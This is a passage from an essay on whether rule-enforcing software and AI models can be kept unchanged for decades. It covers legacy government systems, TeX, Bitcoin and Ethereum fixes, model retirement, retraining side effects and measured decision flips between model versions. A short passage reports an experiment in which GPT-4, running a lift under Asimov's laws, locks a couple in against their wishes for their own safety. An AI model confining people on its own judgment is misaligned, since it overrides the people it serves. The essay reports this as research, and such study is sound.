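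Lawmakers soften changes in the law with transitional provisions, such as the one that Bae studied, and Korea's Constitutional Court weighs people's reliance on an old rule against the purpose of a change. The maintainers of the press enforcer could similarly give owners of old presses three years to apply for a licence. That would be considerate and would probably prevent a good deal of anger. But the founding text contains no three-year delay, so the maintainers would be adding a rule of their own to return to the original one.

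### Bitcoin's second issue of coins

For a fix that restored what people had understood the rule to be, Bitcoin is a good example. New bitcoins come into existence as a reward for adding a block of transactions to the public record. The reward began at 50 coins and halves every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years. The total therefore approaches

210,000 × 50 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 21 million coins

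The software calculated each halving by shifting a binary number one place to the right. It stores the reward in hundred-millionths of a coin, so the reward starts at 5 billion units, reaches zero after 33 halvings, about 132 years after the start, and should then stay there. But the number has 64 binary places, and the standard for the programming language C++ does not define the result of shifting such a number by 64 places or more. Many processors treat a shift of 64 places as a shift of zero places. On those machines, the reward would have returned to 50 coins after 64 halvings, about 256 years in, and the entire schedule for issuing coins would have restarted.

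On April Fools' Day, the Bitcoin developer Pieter Wuille (2014) proposed a correction to Bitcoin in *A finite monetary supply for Bitcoin*, now known as BIP 42. He pretended that Bitcoin's creator had meant the supply to grow forever, as if a new gold mine were discovered every 256 years. His email to other developers, *Finite monetary supply for Bitcoin*, presented the fix as a controversial plan to limit Bitcoin's supply. That evening, a developer called schildbach (2014) asked in *Revert "Add BIP 42"* for the proposal to be removed in case someone took it seriously. Gregory Maxwell, another developer, replied twenty minutes later that it was a serious change with a humorous explanation, and that nobody should want an infinite supply because of a software oversight. The proposal's official status is now "Deployed".

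The joke works because Bitcoin has no constitution apart from its software. If the code is the rule, Wuille did change the rule. But there are good reasons to side with Maxwell. People already believed that the supply was limited, and nobody had yet received a coin from the second issue, which was about 250 years away. A reworded copy of the proposal, *Fix Platform Dependent Block Reward Issue*, also stresses that the old code's behaviour was undefined in C++, so the code did not determine what would happen, and two machines could have produced different results.

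The last point depends on when the developers found the fault. If they had found it ten years after the second issue began, when people had already earned and spent the new coins, the same fix would have taken away income that people relied on, and many of them would have called it a change to the rule. A founder therefore has good reason to look for errors early, before anyone depends on them. This case was also easy because the rule was arithmetic, so once someone had noticed the fault, there was hardly any doubt about the right answer. Few disputes about what counts as a printing press will have such a clear answer.

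### How common each kind is

If a fix brings the enforcer back to a clear text and changes no other decisions, it is not a reinterpretation that founders need to worry about. A fix that settles a case the text leaves open is such a reinterpretation, even if it is sensible. Correcting a long-standing error also counts as one if the founders care about the decisions people live under, and for them leaving the error alone is the faithful choice. Founders who care only about the text would see the correction as a repair.

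No one knows how often maintainers make each kind of fix. Colorado's corrections would be a natural place to start counting, but Citron reports only some of them, and later descriptions blur the distinction. She called the 900 rules incorrect in 2008, but in 2020 Calo and Citron described them as rules that had never gone through public rulemaking, which would also be true of a reasonable rule that filled a gap. The studies of copyright, housing benefits and elections examine how rules were encoded rather than how the code was repaired, and Bae compares programs with practice but doesn't follow any program through years of maintenance.

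To fill this gap, researchers would need a long series of fixes from one system, the legal text in force at each date, and the decisions of the old and new versions on the same cases. Lawyers who did not know what the programmers had decided could then say whether the text required the new version's decision, ruled it out or left it open. For old errors, the researchers would also have to find out how long each had lasted and who had come to depend on it. The study would still cover only the errors that somebody noticed. People harmed by an error complain more than people helped by it, so the recorded fixes may lean in one direction, which matters if their effects add up.

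## Whether an enforcement system can be left alone

The surest way to stop fixes from changing a rule is to forbid fixes. Founders could declare the enforcer finished on its first day, errors included, and order that nobody modify it again. Cases its builders never considered would still arise, but its decisions on the old ones would stay the same. This works only if the enforcer can run for sixty years without maintenance, or with only maintenance that doesn't change its decisions.

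Lehman's first law is mainly about people who want more from a program. Even if everyone were content with the enforcer as it is, several things could still force a change.

### Pressures that nobody chooses

Hardware is the most obvious reason an enforcement system can't be left alone. Disks and processors fail, and after a few decades there may be nothing to replace them with. In the interview *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, says that some manufacturers have gone out of business, so agencies cannot get spare parts.

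Vendors also end support for products that still work. They then stop fixing security holes, and since attackers keep finding new ones, a program can become less safe every year even if its code never changes. Walsh thinks the obscurity of a very old system may keep out ordinary hackers, who would not bother to learn 1980s technology, but not a hostile state. A hostile state would have good reason to learn it if the system ran a country's police.

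The people who can maintain old programs also retire. Many old government programs are in assembly language, in which a programmer writes instructions for one type of processor almost one at a time. Developers can take years to become proficient in the tax authority's assembly code, according to Tax Notes' *IRS Properly Monitoring Code Conversion Project, TIGTA Says*. A shortage of such people does not change the program, but it leaves nobody to repair it when something else goes wrong.

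Finally, the systems connected to an enforcement system change. The Individual Master File of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, holds the tax accounts of individual Americans. A privacy assessment by the IRS (2026) lists more than two dozen connections between the master file and other systems, including some at the Census Bureau and the Social Security Administration. The IRS is rebuilding one of the systems that exchanges files with the master file, a few tax forms at a time. If a connected system starts sending data in a new format, someone has to change the master file or write software to translate the data.

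A ruler can overcome some of these pressures. He can pay young programmers to learn an obsolete programming language, order other agencies to keep their data formats, and exempt the enforcer from new security standards. (American agencies, by contrast, must adopt a stricter way of checking users' identities by 2033, and eight of the eleven systems that GAO singled out cannot do so in their present form.) But he cannot prevent disks from failing, and he has little influence over a foreign chip maker.

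### Old programs on new machines

GAO asked 24 federal agencies to each name the three systems most in need of replacement. They named 69, which GAO scored on 16 attributes such as age, vendor support and security. The eleven highest-scoring systems, described earlier, together cost about $754 million a year to run. Replacing such systems takes a long time. By February 2025, agencies had modernised only three of the ten that GAO picked out in 2019. A year later, Congress had still not acted on GAO's suggestion that it require agencies to plan such replacements.

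Five of these systems are more than fifty years old, but they run mostly on new machines, so their age is less encouraging for a founder than it might seem.

| System | Age of system | Age of oldest hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Defense contracts (Department of Defense) | 60 years | 2 years |
| Tax processing (Treasury) | 59 years | 1 year |
| Clinical and patient administration (Health and Human Services) | 55 years | 1 year |
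| Tax processing (Treasury) | 51 years | 6 months |
| Radiation monitoring (Environmental Protection Agency) | 51 years | 16 years |

Four of the five systems run on hardware no more than two years old, so somebody must have moved them from machine to machine many times. The radiation monitoring system is the exception, and vendors no longer support any of its hardware or software.

The closest thing to a system that people have left alone is one at the Department of the Interior that supports the operation of dams and power plants. Both the system and its oldest hardware are 23 years old. It still works, but vendors support none of it, and the department plans to finish replacing it by August 2027.

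This is weak evidence about what is possible. GAO asked for the worst systems, so a machine that had run without trouble since 1985 might not be on the list. The figures also don't separate the maintenance that kept a program running from the maintenance needed because lawmakers changed its rules, and the tax programs needed both. The figures do suggest that an owner who wants sixty years of service should expect to replace the hardware repeatedly.

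Isolating a system from networks removes some of the pressure to update it. One agency told GAO that parts of its system could no longer receive software updates, so it had disconnected the system from its network and the internet. An enforcer could work this way only if people carried inspectors' reports in and seizure orders out by hand. That would be slow, but founders who care more about constancy than speed might accept it.

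### Moving the American tax accounts

The IRS has spent years moving part of the Individual Master File, which dates from the 1960s, to a new programming language. According to the IRS's description of the project, two of the file's most complex programs enter transactions in each taxpayer's account, settle the account and decide whether to send a refund or a notice. Congress often changes the tax law, so the rules they apply are hardly founding rules. But as in the French migration, the new programs were supposed to do exactly what the old ones did.

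The IRS began to replace the master file in 2009. According to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025), the agency had spent $2 billion on this by September 2024 and planned to finish in fiscal year 2028. One important milestone had slipped by nine years. The agency started translating the two central programs from assembly language into Java, a modern language, in April 2016.

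TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, describes how the IRS checked the translation. The team compared the outputs of the old and new programs, which had to match. Some mismatches came from mistakes in the Java code, and others from faulty logic or inconsistent data in the old system. The team labeled a third group "Acceptable Differences", which it would leave in place once tests showed they did no harm in other systems.

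These categories show how much judgment remains even when the goal is identical output. Somebody had to decide that some disagreements between the two programs did not matter. These may have been differences in formatting, such as the order of two entries, but TIGTA does not report how many there were or whether any affected a taxpayer. A mismatch caused by faulty logic in the old system is harder to judge. The team could copy the fault into Java, which preserves the decisions people have lived with, or correct it, which may be closer to the law.

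The IRS also loosened its standard as the deadline approached. It first required the new engine to complete 38 processing cycles with no defects before running alongside the old one. In September 2023 the team reported that it would not manage this in time. Two months later the chief information officer approved a plan to test all the key cycles and fix as many defects as possible instead. The two systems would run in parallel from April to December 2024, so the new one would not handle the busiest weeks of the filing season until it had replaced the old one. The IRS estimated that a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million. Founders may require a perfect match before any migration, but their successors will also have to pay for delays.

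The IRS had planned to switch to the new engine in January 2025, but its commissioner, Danny Werfel, told Nextgov/FCW that it would hold off "out of an abundance of caution" (*IRS will stick with legacy processing system for the upcoming tax season*, 2024). In March 2025 the IRS paused its modernisation programmes to reconsider its priorities, but the new engine still went into service. The *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* reports that both programs have run consistently in production since the middle of 2025, so early 2026 was presumably their first peak season. In May 2026 the master file still ran every night on a mainframe, a large central computer, and the IRS was still moving the programs that prepare transactions for posting out of assembly language.

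Neither TIGTA nor the IRS gives a count of accounts that came out differently because of the switch. Programs can run consistently, in the sense of finishing their work, and still send out some wrong refunds. The French evidence is stronger here because the company that worked on the new compiler claimed identical results. The American team also had to match a system whose rules kept changing between filing seasons, a difficulty that an enforcer of founding rules would not face.

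The Social Security Administration has mostly kept its old software. Federal News Radio's *SSA on track to modernize IT systems over next 5 years* (2018) described a plan to move from COBOL, a business programming language from 1959, to languages such as Java. In September 2026, ExecutiveBiz's *SSA Issues IT Support Services Recompete Solicitation* reported that the agency still ran mainframe programs in COBOL, assembly language and FORTRAN and was looking for contractors to support them.

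There are good reasons to be cautious about replacing old systems. GAO's *Federal Efforts to Update Old IT are Years Behind Schedule* (2025) reports that when the Department of Education launched a new system for student aid applications in 2023, errors affected about 30 per cent of the forms. MS NOW's opinion piece *DOGE’s new plan to overhaul the Social Security Administration* defends the old technology, noting that COBOL received an updated standard in 2023 and that Social Security has modernised its systems continuously since 1982. This is a reasonable defence of old languages, but it doesn't support leaving a system alone, because the agency has avoided a risky replacement by maintaining its systems for more than forty years.

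### Emulating the old machine

IBM designed its System/360 mainframes of 1964 so that the same program could run on every model, and it has kept later mainframes largely compatible with them. A program from the 1960s can therefore run on a machine that an agency bought last year. If a type of machine has disappeared, its old code can still run unchanged on an emulator, a program that imitates the old processor instruction by instruction.

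Both methods depend on keeping the processor's instructions, and the exact effect of each, constant. That takes continuous work, but the work doesn't involve deciding what a rule means. Chip designers build a new processor to an old specification, or programmers rewrite the emulator when the computer it runs on becomes obsolete. Since each instruction has a precise definition, they can test the result thoroughly. This part of the task is close to Lehman's S-type.

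Emulation would have saved the leaflet company in the printing-press story. If the maintainers had run the old register in an emulator in year 58 instead of redesigning it, each of the company's forty printers would have kept its own entry and stayed below the limit.

Emulation would have been inconvenient and carried some risk. An emulated program keeps its old security holes, because it is the same program. It also still requires data in its original format. The inspectors' newer software would need a translator to fill in the old fields, and whoever wrote it would have to decide what to put in a field marked "machine" when an inspector reports a server. Emulation preserves the decisions the old code makes for a given input, but that input would now be chosen by newer software that somebody has to maintain.

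### Knuth's frozen typesetting program

The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote TeX, a typesetting program that mathematicians and physicists still use. In *The Future of TeX and METAFONT* (1990) he announced that he would add nothing more to it and correct only serious errors. He thought an unchanging system had great value, even though people can always improve a complex one. Each round of corrections adds a digit of π to the version number, which has stood at 3.141592653 since 2021. When Knuth dies, the version number is to become π, and any remaining bugs will be left in place and treated as features.

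TeX is the clearest precedent for what a founder wants, including in how it treats old errors. Knuth made it calculate line and page breaks in whole numbers, using a unit of 1/65,536 of a printer's point, so that rounding differences between computers cannot push a word onto the next line. He also published a conformance test, an artificial document that exercises almost every part of the program, and asked that nobody call a program TeX unless it passes.

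However, Knuth froze only the middle of a longer process. TeX takes a text file, a set of font measurements and a collection of macros (short commands that stand for longer ones), and produces a description of the pages. Other programs display or print the pages, and programmers have replaced those programs many times. Programmers also translate Knuth's source code into C so that it runs on current computers. To get the same pages from an old document, a user has to keep the old fonts and macros as well, and many authors rely on macro packages that other people keep revising.

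TeX had two further advantages over an enforcer. It did not have to decide whether a new kind of object was covered by an existing term, and people who found it too limited could switch to other software. Those who wanted PDF output or better support for other scripts moved to successors with their own names, such as pdfTeX and XeTeX, so Knuth could ignore the demand for those changes. It would be similarly easy to leave an enforcer alone if everyone who disliked the licensing rule could choose a different one, but a legal order usually doesn't allow that.

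### Contracts that nobody can edit

Knuth can still edit TeX, but nobody can edit the programs that people publish on Ethereum, a network of computers that jointly keep a record of payments. These small programs, called contracts, hold money and pay it out under set conditions. Some authors, however, build in a way to redirect users to a newer contract.

The network charges for every step of a calculation in units called gas, and a calculation that runs out of gas fails. Under one common method of payment, a contract that receives money gets only 2,300 gas to respond. In 2019 Martin Holst Swende, an Ethereum developer, wrote EIP-1884, a proposal to raise the gas cost of several operations. The network's records had grown, so lookups took longer, and an attacker could have slowed the network with underpriced lookups. The change took effect that December and raised the cost of reading one stored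 value from 200 gas to 800.

Suppose a contract reads three stored values before it accepts a payment. The reads would use 600 gas before the change, well within the allowance, and 2,400 afterwards, which exceeds it. The contract would accept a payment one day and reject an identical one the next, even though nobody had changed its code. The proposal had warned that some existing contracts might break in this way.

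On Ethereum, a frozen program's decision depends on both the case and the current list of prices, which can still change. The developers who changed the prices were maintaining the network. They were not trying to alter any contract, but a few contracts happened to depend on prices they needed to change.

Ordinary computers also have such hidden inputs, including time. In early tests, the IRS's new tax engine took 4.6 hours to do work it had to finish in three, until the team gave it more computing capacity. Suppose the printing-press enforcer allows one minute for each case and leaves the press alone if it has no answer by then. On a slower platform, it would start to run out of time on the longest files, which probably belong to the largest publishers. Those publishers would in practice no longer need licences, even though the written rule, the code and the weights had not changed.

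### Hosted models and stored weights

Most organisations that use an advanced AI model send requests to a company that runs the model on its own computers. The company retires older models on a published schedule, partly because keeping each one in service costs money. OpenAI, for example, retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026. A founder who relied on a hosted model would have to accept a new one when the company retired the old one, and the new model might decide some cases differently.

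Founders who hold the weights are in a much better position. Running a model is only arithmetic, so any computer with enough memory can do it, however slowly. But they also need the program that carries out the calculation, the rules for splitting text into the pieces the model reads, and the standing instructions it receives with every case. If someone changes how the text is split, the same report reaches the model as a different series of numbers.

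Even the arithmetic can vary. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1. Different chips, and different software on the same chip, add up a model's numbers in different orders. The differences are usually tiny, but a model chooses each word by comparing scores, and when two scores are almost equal, a tiny difference can change the word and everything after it. A rotary press will hardly ever produce such a tie, but an office printer might. Engineers can prevent these differences by fixing the order of every operation and reproducing it on later machines, much as Knuth did with his whole numbers, though the model then runs somewhat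 slower.

Some developers have promised to keep the weights of retired models. In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025), the AI company Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a less formal promise when GPT-4 left ChatGPT in April 2025, writing that the company would keep the model's weights on a special hard drive for future historians.

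These promises would be of limited use to a founder, because a company can preserve a model's weights without offering to run them or give them to a customer who has built a legal system on them. Anthropic's commitment also lasts only while the company exists, and few founders would want their constitution to depend on the survival of one firm. They would do better to insist from the start on their own copies of the weights and the surrounding software, with a complete written description of the calculation, so that engineers who have never seen the original machines could reproduce it.

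With those precautions, the founding model could probably remain unchanged for sixty years, although nobody has tried anything similar, since the first large language models are less than ten years old. It would work well as a reference version but would be harder to use as the working enforcer, because the translators would have to put every report about a server or an online newspaper into the language of its founding year. Once they can no longer do this reliably, the people who run the system will want to retrain the model.

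## Whether retraining changes the rule

A maintainer can change the speed limit from year 20 by editing one number in one line of code. The trained model that decides what counts as a printing press has no such line. Its answer about an office printer comes from a calculation over all its weights, perhaps billions of them, and the same weights produce its answers about rotary presses and websites. To get a different answer about the printer, the maintainers have to train the model on examples until the answer changes, which also shifts weights that other answers depend on.

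Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, measured how far such side effects spread. They declared which questions each update was supposed to affect, then gave language models narrow updates, such as training on medical questions or on a new policy. They compared the decisions of the old and new versions, mainly on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields. Only about 7 to 36 per cent of the decisions that changed were in the declared area. The figure is low partly because most of the questions lay outside that area, but the changes outside it were still substantial. One medical update altered 9.9 per cent of a model's decisions on other subjects, and most of those went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Average accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points, so a check of the average alone would have shown only a slight improvement.

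Usama and Qadir limited the spread by also training the new version to match the old one's decisions on a broad set of questions. They could then certify that fewer than 5 per cent of decisions outside the declared area had changed. For an enforcer that decides a million cases a year, that limit still allows nearly 50,000 unintended changes.

### What retraining can alter

Training data is the most obvious thing that can differ between training runs. During the pandemic, Wisconsin's unemployment agency had a backlog of 770,000 claims and worked with Google to train a model on past claims. An official later said that the AI had "taught itself all of the eligibility rules" from four million claims that people had decided, and had made no mistakes. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) compare this account with a state audit, which projected weekly error rates of between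 5.5 and 26.8 per cent over the six months the agency used the tool. The agency had tested the model at the start but had no proper procedure for monitoring its accuracy afterwards.

The errors were less harmful than they sound, because the tool could only release a claim for payment or leave it for a person, and officials said it denied nobody benefits. How the tool compared with human staff is also unclear, because the federal measure of staff errors, at 29 to 33 per cent, includes procedural faults such as inadequate explanations.

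The official's description is more revealing than the error rate. A model trained on four million decisions learns whatever those decisions had in common, including the staff's habits and mistakes as well as the law. If the agency retrained it ten years later on the decisions of stricter staff, the new model would probably be stricter too, even if the legislature had not changed the statute.

Retraining can change a model even when the data stays the same. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that models that differ only in their seed can score equally well on the usual tests and then behave differently in practice. The paper calls this underspecification because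 the data and the tests don't determine which of many possible models training will produce.

The printing-press enforcer would be vulnerable to this. In the founding year, nearly every press is a large machine, belongs to someone in the printing trade and serves many readers. A model could learn to recognise presses by any of these features and pass the same tests. With one seed it might rely mostly on the size of the machine, and with another on the number of readers. The two models would give the same rulings for eighteen years and then different rulings on office printers.

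Three other things can change at retraining:

- A new base model brings its own associations with words like "press" and "publish", which it learned before the maintainers gave it any examples.
- The written instructions may be new. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes content moderation in which the platform's policy is part of the text the model receives with each case, so staff can revise the policy without any retraining. But *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that even minor changes in a policy's wording can alter decisions about content that has not changed. A maintainer who merely tidies up the instructions for a new model could therefore change the applied rule.
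- Developers may replace the graders, the people or models that judge answers during training. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model judges which of two answers better fits a written principle, and its judgments train the final model. If a new grader understands "minimise harm" to include harm to reputations and the old one counted only physical injury, the trained model will pick up the wider meaning.

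### Counting decision flips

Suppose the maintainers test an old and a new enforcer on 10,000 yes-or-no cases whose correct answers everyone agrees on. The old version gets 500 wrong and the new one gets 400 wrong. Both versions get 200 of the same cases wrong.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 9,300 | 200 |
| **Old version wrong** | 300 | 200 |

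Accuracy has risen from 95 to 96 per cent, a net gain of 100 cases. But the new version has corrected 300 errors and introduced 200, so 500 people get a different decision.

In general, if the old version makes *a* errors, the new one makes *b* and they share *s*, the number of decision flips is

*a* + *b* − 2*s*

If the old version makes 500 errors and the new one makes 400, the update could change the outcome for anywhere from 100 to 900 people. It would be 100 if the old version also made every error the new one makes, and 900 if the two versions have no errors in common. The accuracy figures are the same in either case, so they are very little help in working out how many people an update affects.

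Researchers have mostly studied the 200 cases that got worse. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) called these negative flips and measured them as a share of all cases, here 2 per cent. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips in many language model updates, with rates reaching more than 60 per cent on some tasks. They were more common when the new model was only slightly better than the old one.

Negative flips can affect very simple questions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example in which an older Qwen model correctly answers that the loudest animal on Earth is the blue whale, and its successor answers that it is the howler monkey. Across six updates of open models, Sheng and Lu found that the old model's low confidence did not fully explain which answers went wrong. Maintainers who rechecked only the cases where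 the old enforcer had low confidence would therefore miss some flips.

The problem became widely known through ChatGPT. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent between the two versions, though the product's name had stayed the same.

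A number is either prime or not, so it is clear which flips are errors. Founders who want the text applied correctly would welcome the 300 corrections in the example and object to the 200 new errors. Founders who want the same decisions as on the first day would object to all 500 flips. For cases that the text leaves open, such as the unlicensed news site, maintainers can count the flips but cannot sort them into corrections and errors.

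### One written standard, successive models

The best recent measurements come from models that grade work against a fixed written standard. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave twenty models the official review form of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and had them rate papers submitted for 2027 from 1 to 4, where 3 or 4 favours acceptance. In the main sample of 24 papers, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, favoured accepting 82 per cent. The next three versions favoured accepting 46, 54 and 17 per cent, and Opus 5.5, released in September, favoured accepting 12 per cent. The figure for human reviewers was 31 per cent.

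Of the 22 papers that Guo could compare between Opus 4.6 and 5.5, 15 moved from acceptance to rejection and none moved the other way. Running either version a second time changed the outcome for only one paper, so chance explains little of this shift. The acceptance rate fell by 52 percentage points on a random sample of 183 papers, and by 53 points between two versions of Google's Gemini on a sample of 60. OpenAI's models were steadier, with acceptance rates between 0 and 29 per cent in every generation.

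A more precise instruction did not fix this. Guo told the models that about 30 per cent of submissions are accepted and that roughly the top 30 per cent should get a 3 or 4. Opus 4.6 then favoured accepting 92 per cent and Opus 5.5 still 12 per cent. A reviewer who sees one paper at a time can only guess whether it belongs in the top 30 per cent. An enforcer that decides cases separately would have the same difficulty with any rule that depends on how a case compares with others.

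To find the stage at which the versions begin to differ, Guo also removed all scores and recommendations from the reviews and had each version rate both versions' criticisms. Replacing the older version's criticisms with the newer one's lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points on average. When Guo had the reviews rewritten in neutral language, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and those from Opus 4.6 listed 12. Another model checked these weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83 per cent of those from Opus 5.5 and 87 per cent of those from Opus 4.6.

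The newer version differed mainly in finding more faults, and most of those faults seem to have been real. That makes the change harder to condemn, because a reviewer should catch real problems. But an enforcer that notices twice as much under the same rule will penalise more people. For example, a retrained press enforcer might notice in an inspector's report that an accountant's printer also produces a chess club's magazine, and demand a licence where the old version ignored that detail.

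If an update only makes a model stricter or more lenient, maintainers can correct for it. In Guo's second batch of papers, Opus 4.6 and 5.5 ranked 57 papers in a fairly similar order (a correlation of 0.73), although their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found similar shifts in essay marking. Twelve models marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam by its official criteria, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Each of the five version changes moved the average mark by between 19 and 133 points. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient from version 4 to 4.5, then 133 points harsher in version 4.6.

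Marking the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have detected four of the five shifts. Calibrating each version against 100 essays with human marks removed the average difference between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Individual decisions were harder to correct. With one particularly harsh model, calibration still left 26 per cent of all essays on the wrong side of a pass mark of 600, according to the human marks.

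Calibration cannot help when a new version puts cases in a different order. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals by the same criteria. If a funder had selected the top 30 per cent each time, the upgrades would have changed 37, 39 and 59 per cent of the selection. The upgrades did not shift scoring in a common direction. The new Qwen model was more lenient, the new Gemma model was possibly stricter, and the new Mistral model gave 93 per cent of proposals the same score while writing a separate justification for each. For Qwen and Gemma, Zhang and Yang also gave both versions identical background facts. This hardly narrowed the gap, so the difference lay mostly in how the versions judged rather than in their background knowledge.

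These results probably overstate the danger for a licensing rule, because "Is this paper good enough?" is a vaguer question than "Is this a printing press?" and many papers are borderline. Guo's and Sunkavalli's studies are also single-author preprints. But they are good evidence that successive models can apply the same written standard differently, even when the models come from the same company and are released within months of each other.

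### Amending a specification and reinterpreting it

Some developers publish the rules they train their models to follow, so outsiders can see when the text changes. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, barred models from providing content that would be inappropriate in a professional setting, such as erotica and extreme gore. The February 2025 version allowed such material in scientific, historical, news, creative and other contexts where it was appropriate. If a later model wrote a gory battle scene that an earlier one had refused to write, the change would be an open amendment, much like a new act of parliament.

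A change that no published text explains is harder to classify. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and recorded when they refused. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. But in August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse much more material related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began to refuse material on medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues could not tell from outside whether the company had changed an internal rule, altered a filter or retrained something for an unrelated reason.

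Running the old and new models on the same cases, each with both the old and new text, would separate amendments from reinterpretations. Decisions that change when only the text changes are due to the amendment, and those that change when only the model changes are reinterpretations. This test is easy when the policy is part of the instructions, but much harder when developers train the rules into the weights, because the new model and the new text then arrive together.

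The comparison also requires each model to stay the same. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) recorded the judgments of several chatbots every day for a month and found shifts that lasted for days. Claude Opus 5, for example, answered markedly more neutrally on five days in the week before its successor's release. Founders who keep their own copy of the weights would avoid this problem. They would also have an easier task than Dai and colleagues, because founding rules have no amendments, so any decision that flips after retraining is a reinterpretation.

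### When the wording is ambiguous

Developers amend their specifications partly because the text does not settle every case. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under these laws during a lockdown for a deadly virus, and that a couple wanted to go down to the lobby. GPT-4 responded by locking them in the lift for their own safety. Later in the conversation, after some time had supposedly passed, the same model under the same laws let them out because keeping them there would do more harm than good.

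Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as a demand for a persuasive paragraph, with no caveats, promising a company's board that moving to cloud computing will halve its costs. Twelve leading models gave substantially different responses to more than 70,000 of them.

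They then had three models judge whether responses from OpenAI's models complied with the company's Model Spec. Any two judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time. Agreement among all three, corrected for chance, was 0.42, where 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement arose because the judges interpreted the text differently. All five OpenAI models failed the check in 9.7 per cent of the cases where their responses differed most, against 0.7 per cent where they differed little. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the text contradicts itself or is unclear in those places. They designed the requests to be difficult, so such conflicts are presumably much rarer in ordinary use.

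Ambiguity of this kind matters for retraining because each new model has to resolve it again. He and colleagues tested two ways to reduce it, using 5,000 scenarios from real conversations with chatbots. In the first, they repeatedly rewrote an ambiguous rule until a panel of models disagreed less about what it required. In the second, they left the rule unchanged and gave the models instructions for interpreting it, similar to the principles courts use when they follow the ordinary meaning of words or the purpose of a law. Both methods significantly reduced disagreement.

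The founders of the press rule could use the first method before they adopt their text, but nobody could use it afterwards. They could also include instructions for interpretation, which would still apply to machines that nobody had imagined. For example, if the founders had said that the rule's purpose was to control mass publication, an instruction to follow that purpose would point towards licensing the news site. Agreement among models is a limited test, though, because models on a panel can share a misreading, as copies of a stored judge would.

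*Case as Judge* relies on stored decisions instead of the policy's wording. A vote among the most similar earlier cases decides each new case, and staff change the policy by relabelling the earlier ones. As long as nobody relabels them or replaces the software that measures similarity, the same case gets the same result. That consistency appeals to founders, but the first website would have had no close precedent among stored decisions about printing works.

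### Networks that stop learning

Maintainers may not always be able to retrain the model when they need to, although we have assumed so far that they can. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (2024) found in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that retraining can become difficult. In one experiment, they trained a network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each of which involved telling two kinds of picture apart. The network got about 89 per cent right on early tasks but only 77 per cent on the last, roughly the same as a much simpler linear model. Over time, many of its units stopped contributing anything useful.

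Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a small number of the least useful units to random values. Clare Lyle and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, got good results from keeping the weights small and normalising the signals that pass between layers. These experiments used far smaller networks than today's language models, and an enforcer that maintainers retrain once a year would go through 60 rounds of training, not 2,000, so it is uncertain how serious the problem would be.

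Maintainers can also keep a network from losing its ability to learn by starting each retraining from a new base model or from the stored original. But as with any replacement, past decisions then no longer carry over by default, so starting fresh may change more decisions than the gradual training it replaces.

### Whether stronger models would follow the rule more closely

A defender of AI enforcement can reply that much of this instability comes from immature technology. Weak models misread instructions and miss facts in different ways, so replacing one with another changes decisions. As models improve, their decisions should come closer to what the text says, and therefore to each other. On this view, retraining would make enforcement more faithful to the text over time.

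*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The study gave several recent models the written moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and tested them on 4,000 posts. The models mostly reached the same decisions, although they came from different companies and so had less in common than successive versions of one model usually do. Agreement was lowest on posts that Bluesky had moderated, but even there it was 0.78 between Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect. None of the four main models flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified news media, universities and similar organisations. When the models received the policy's specific definitions and exceptions as well as its labels, they flagged roughly half as many posts and came closer to human judgments.

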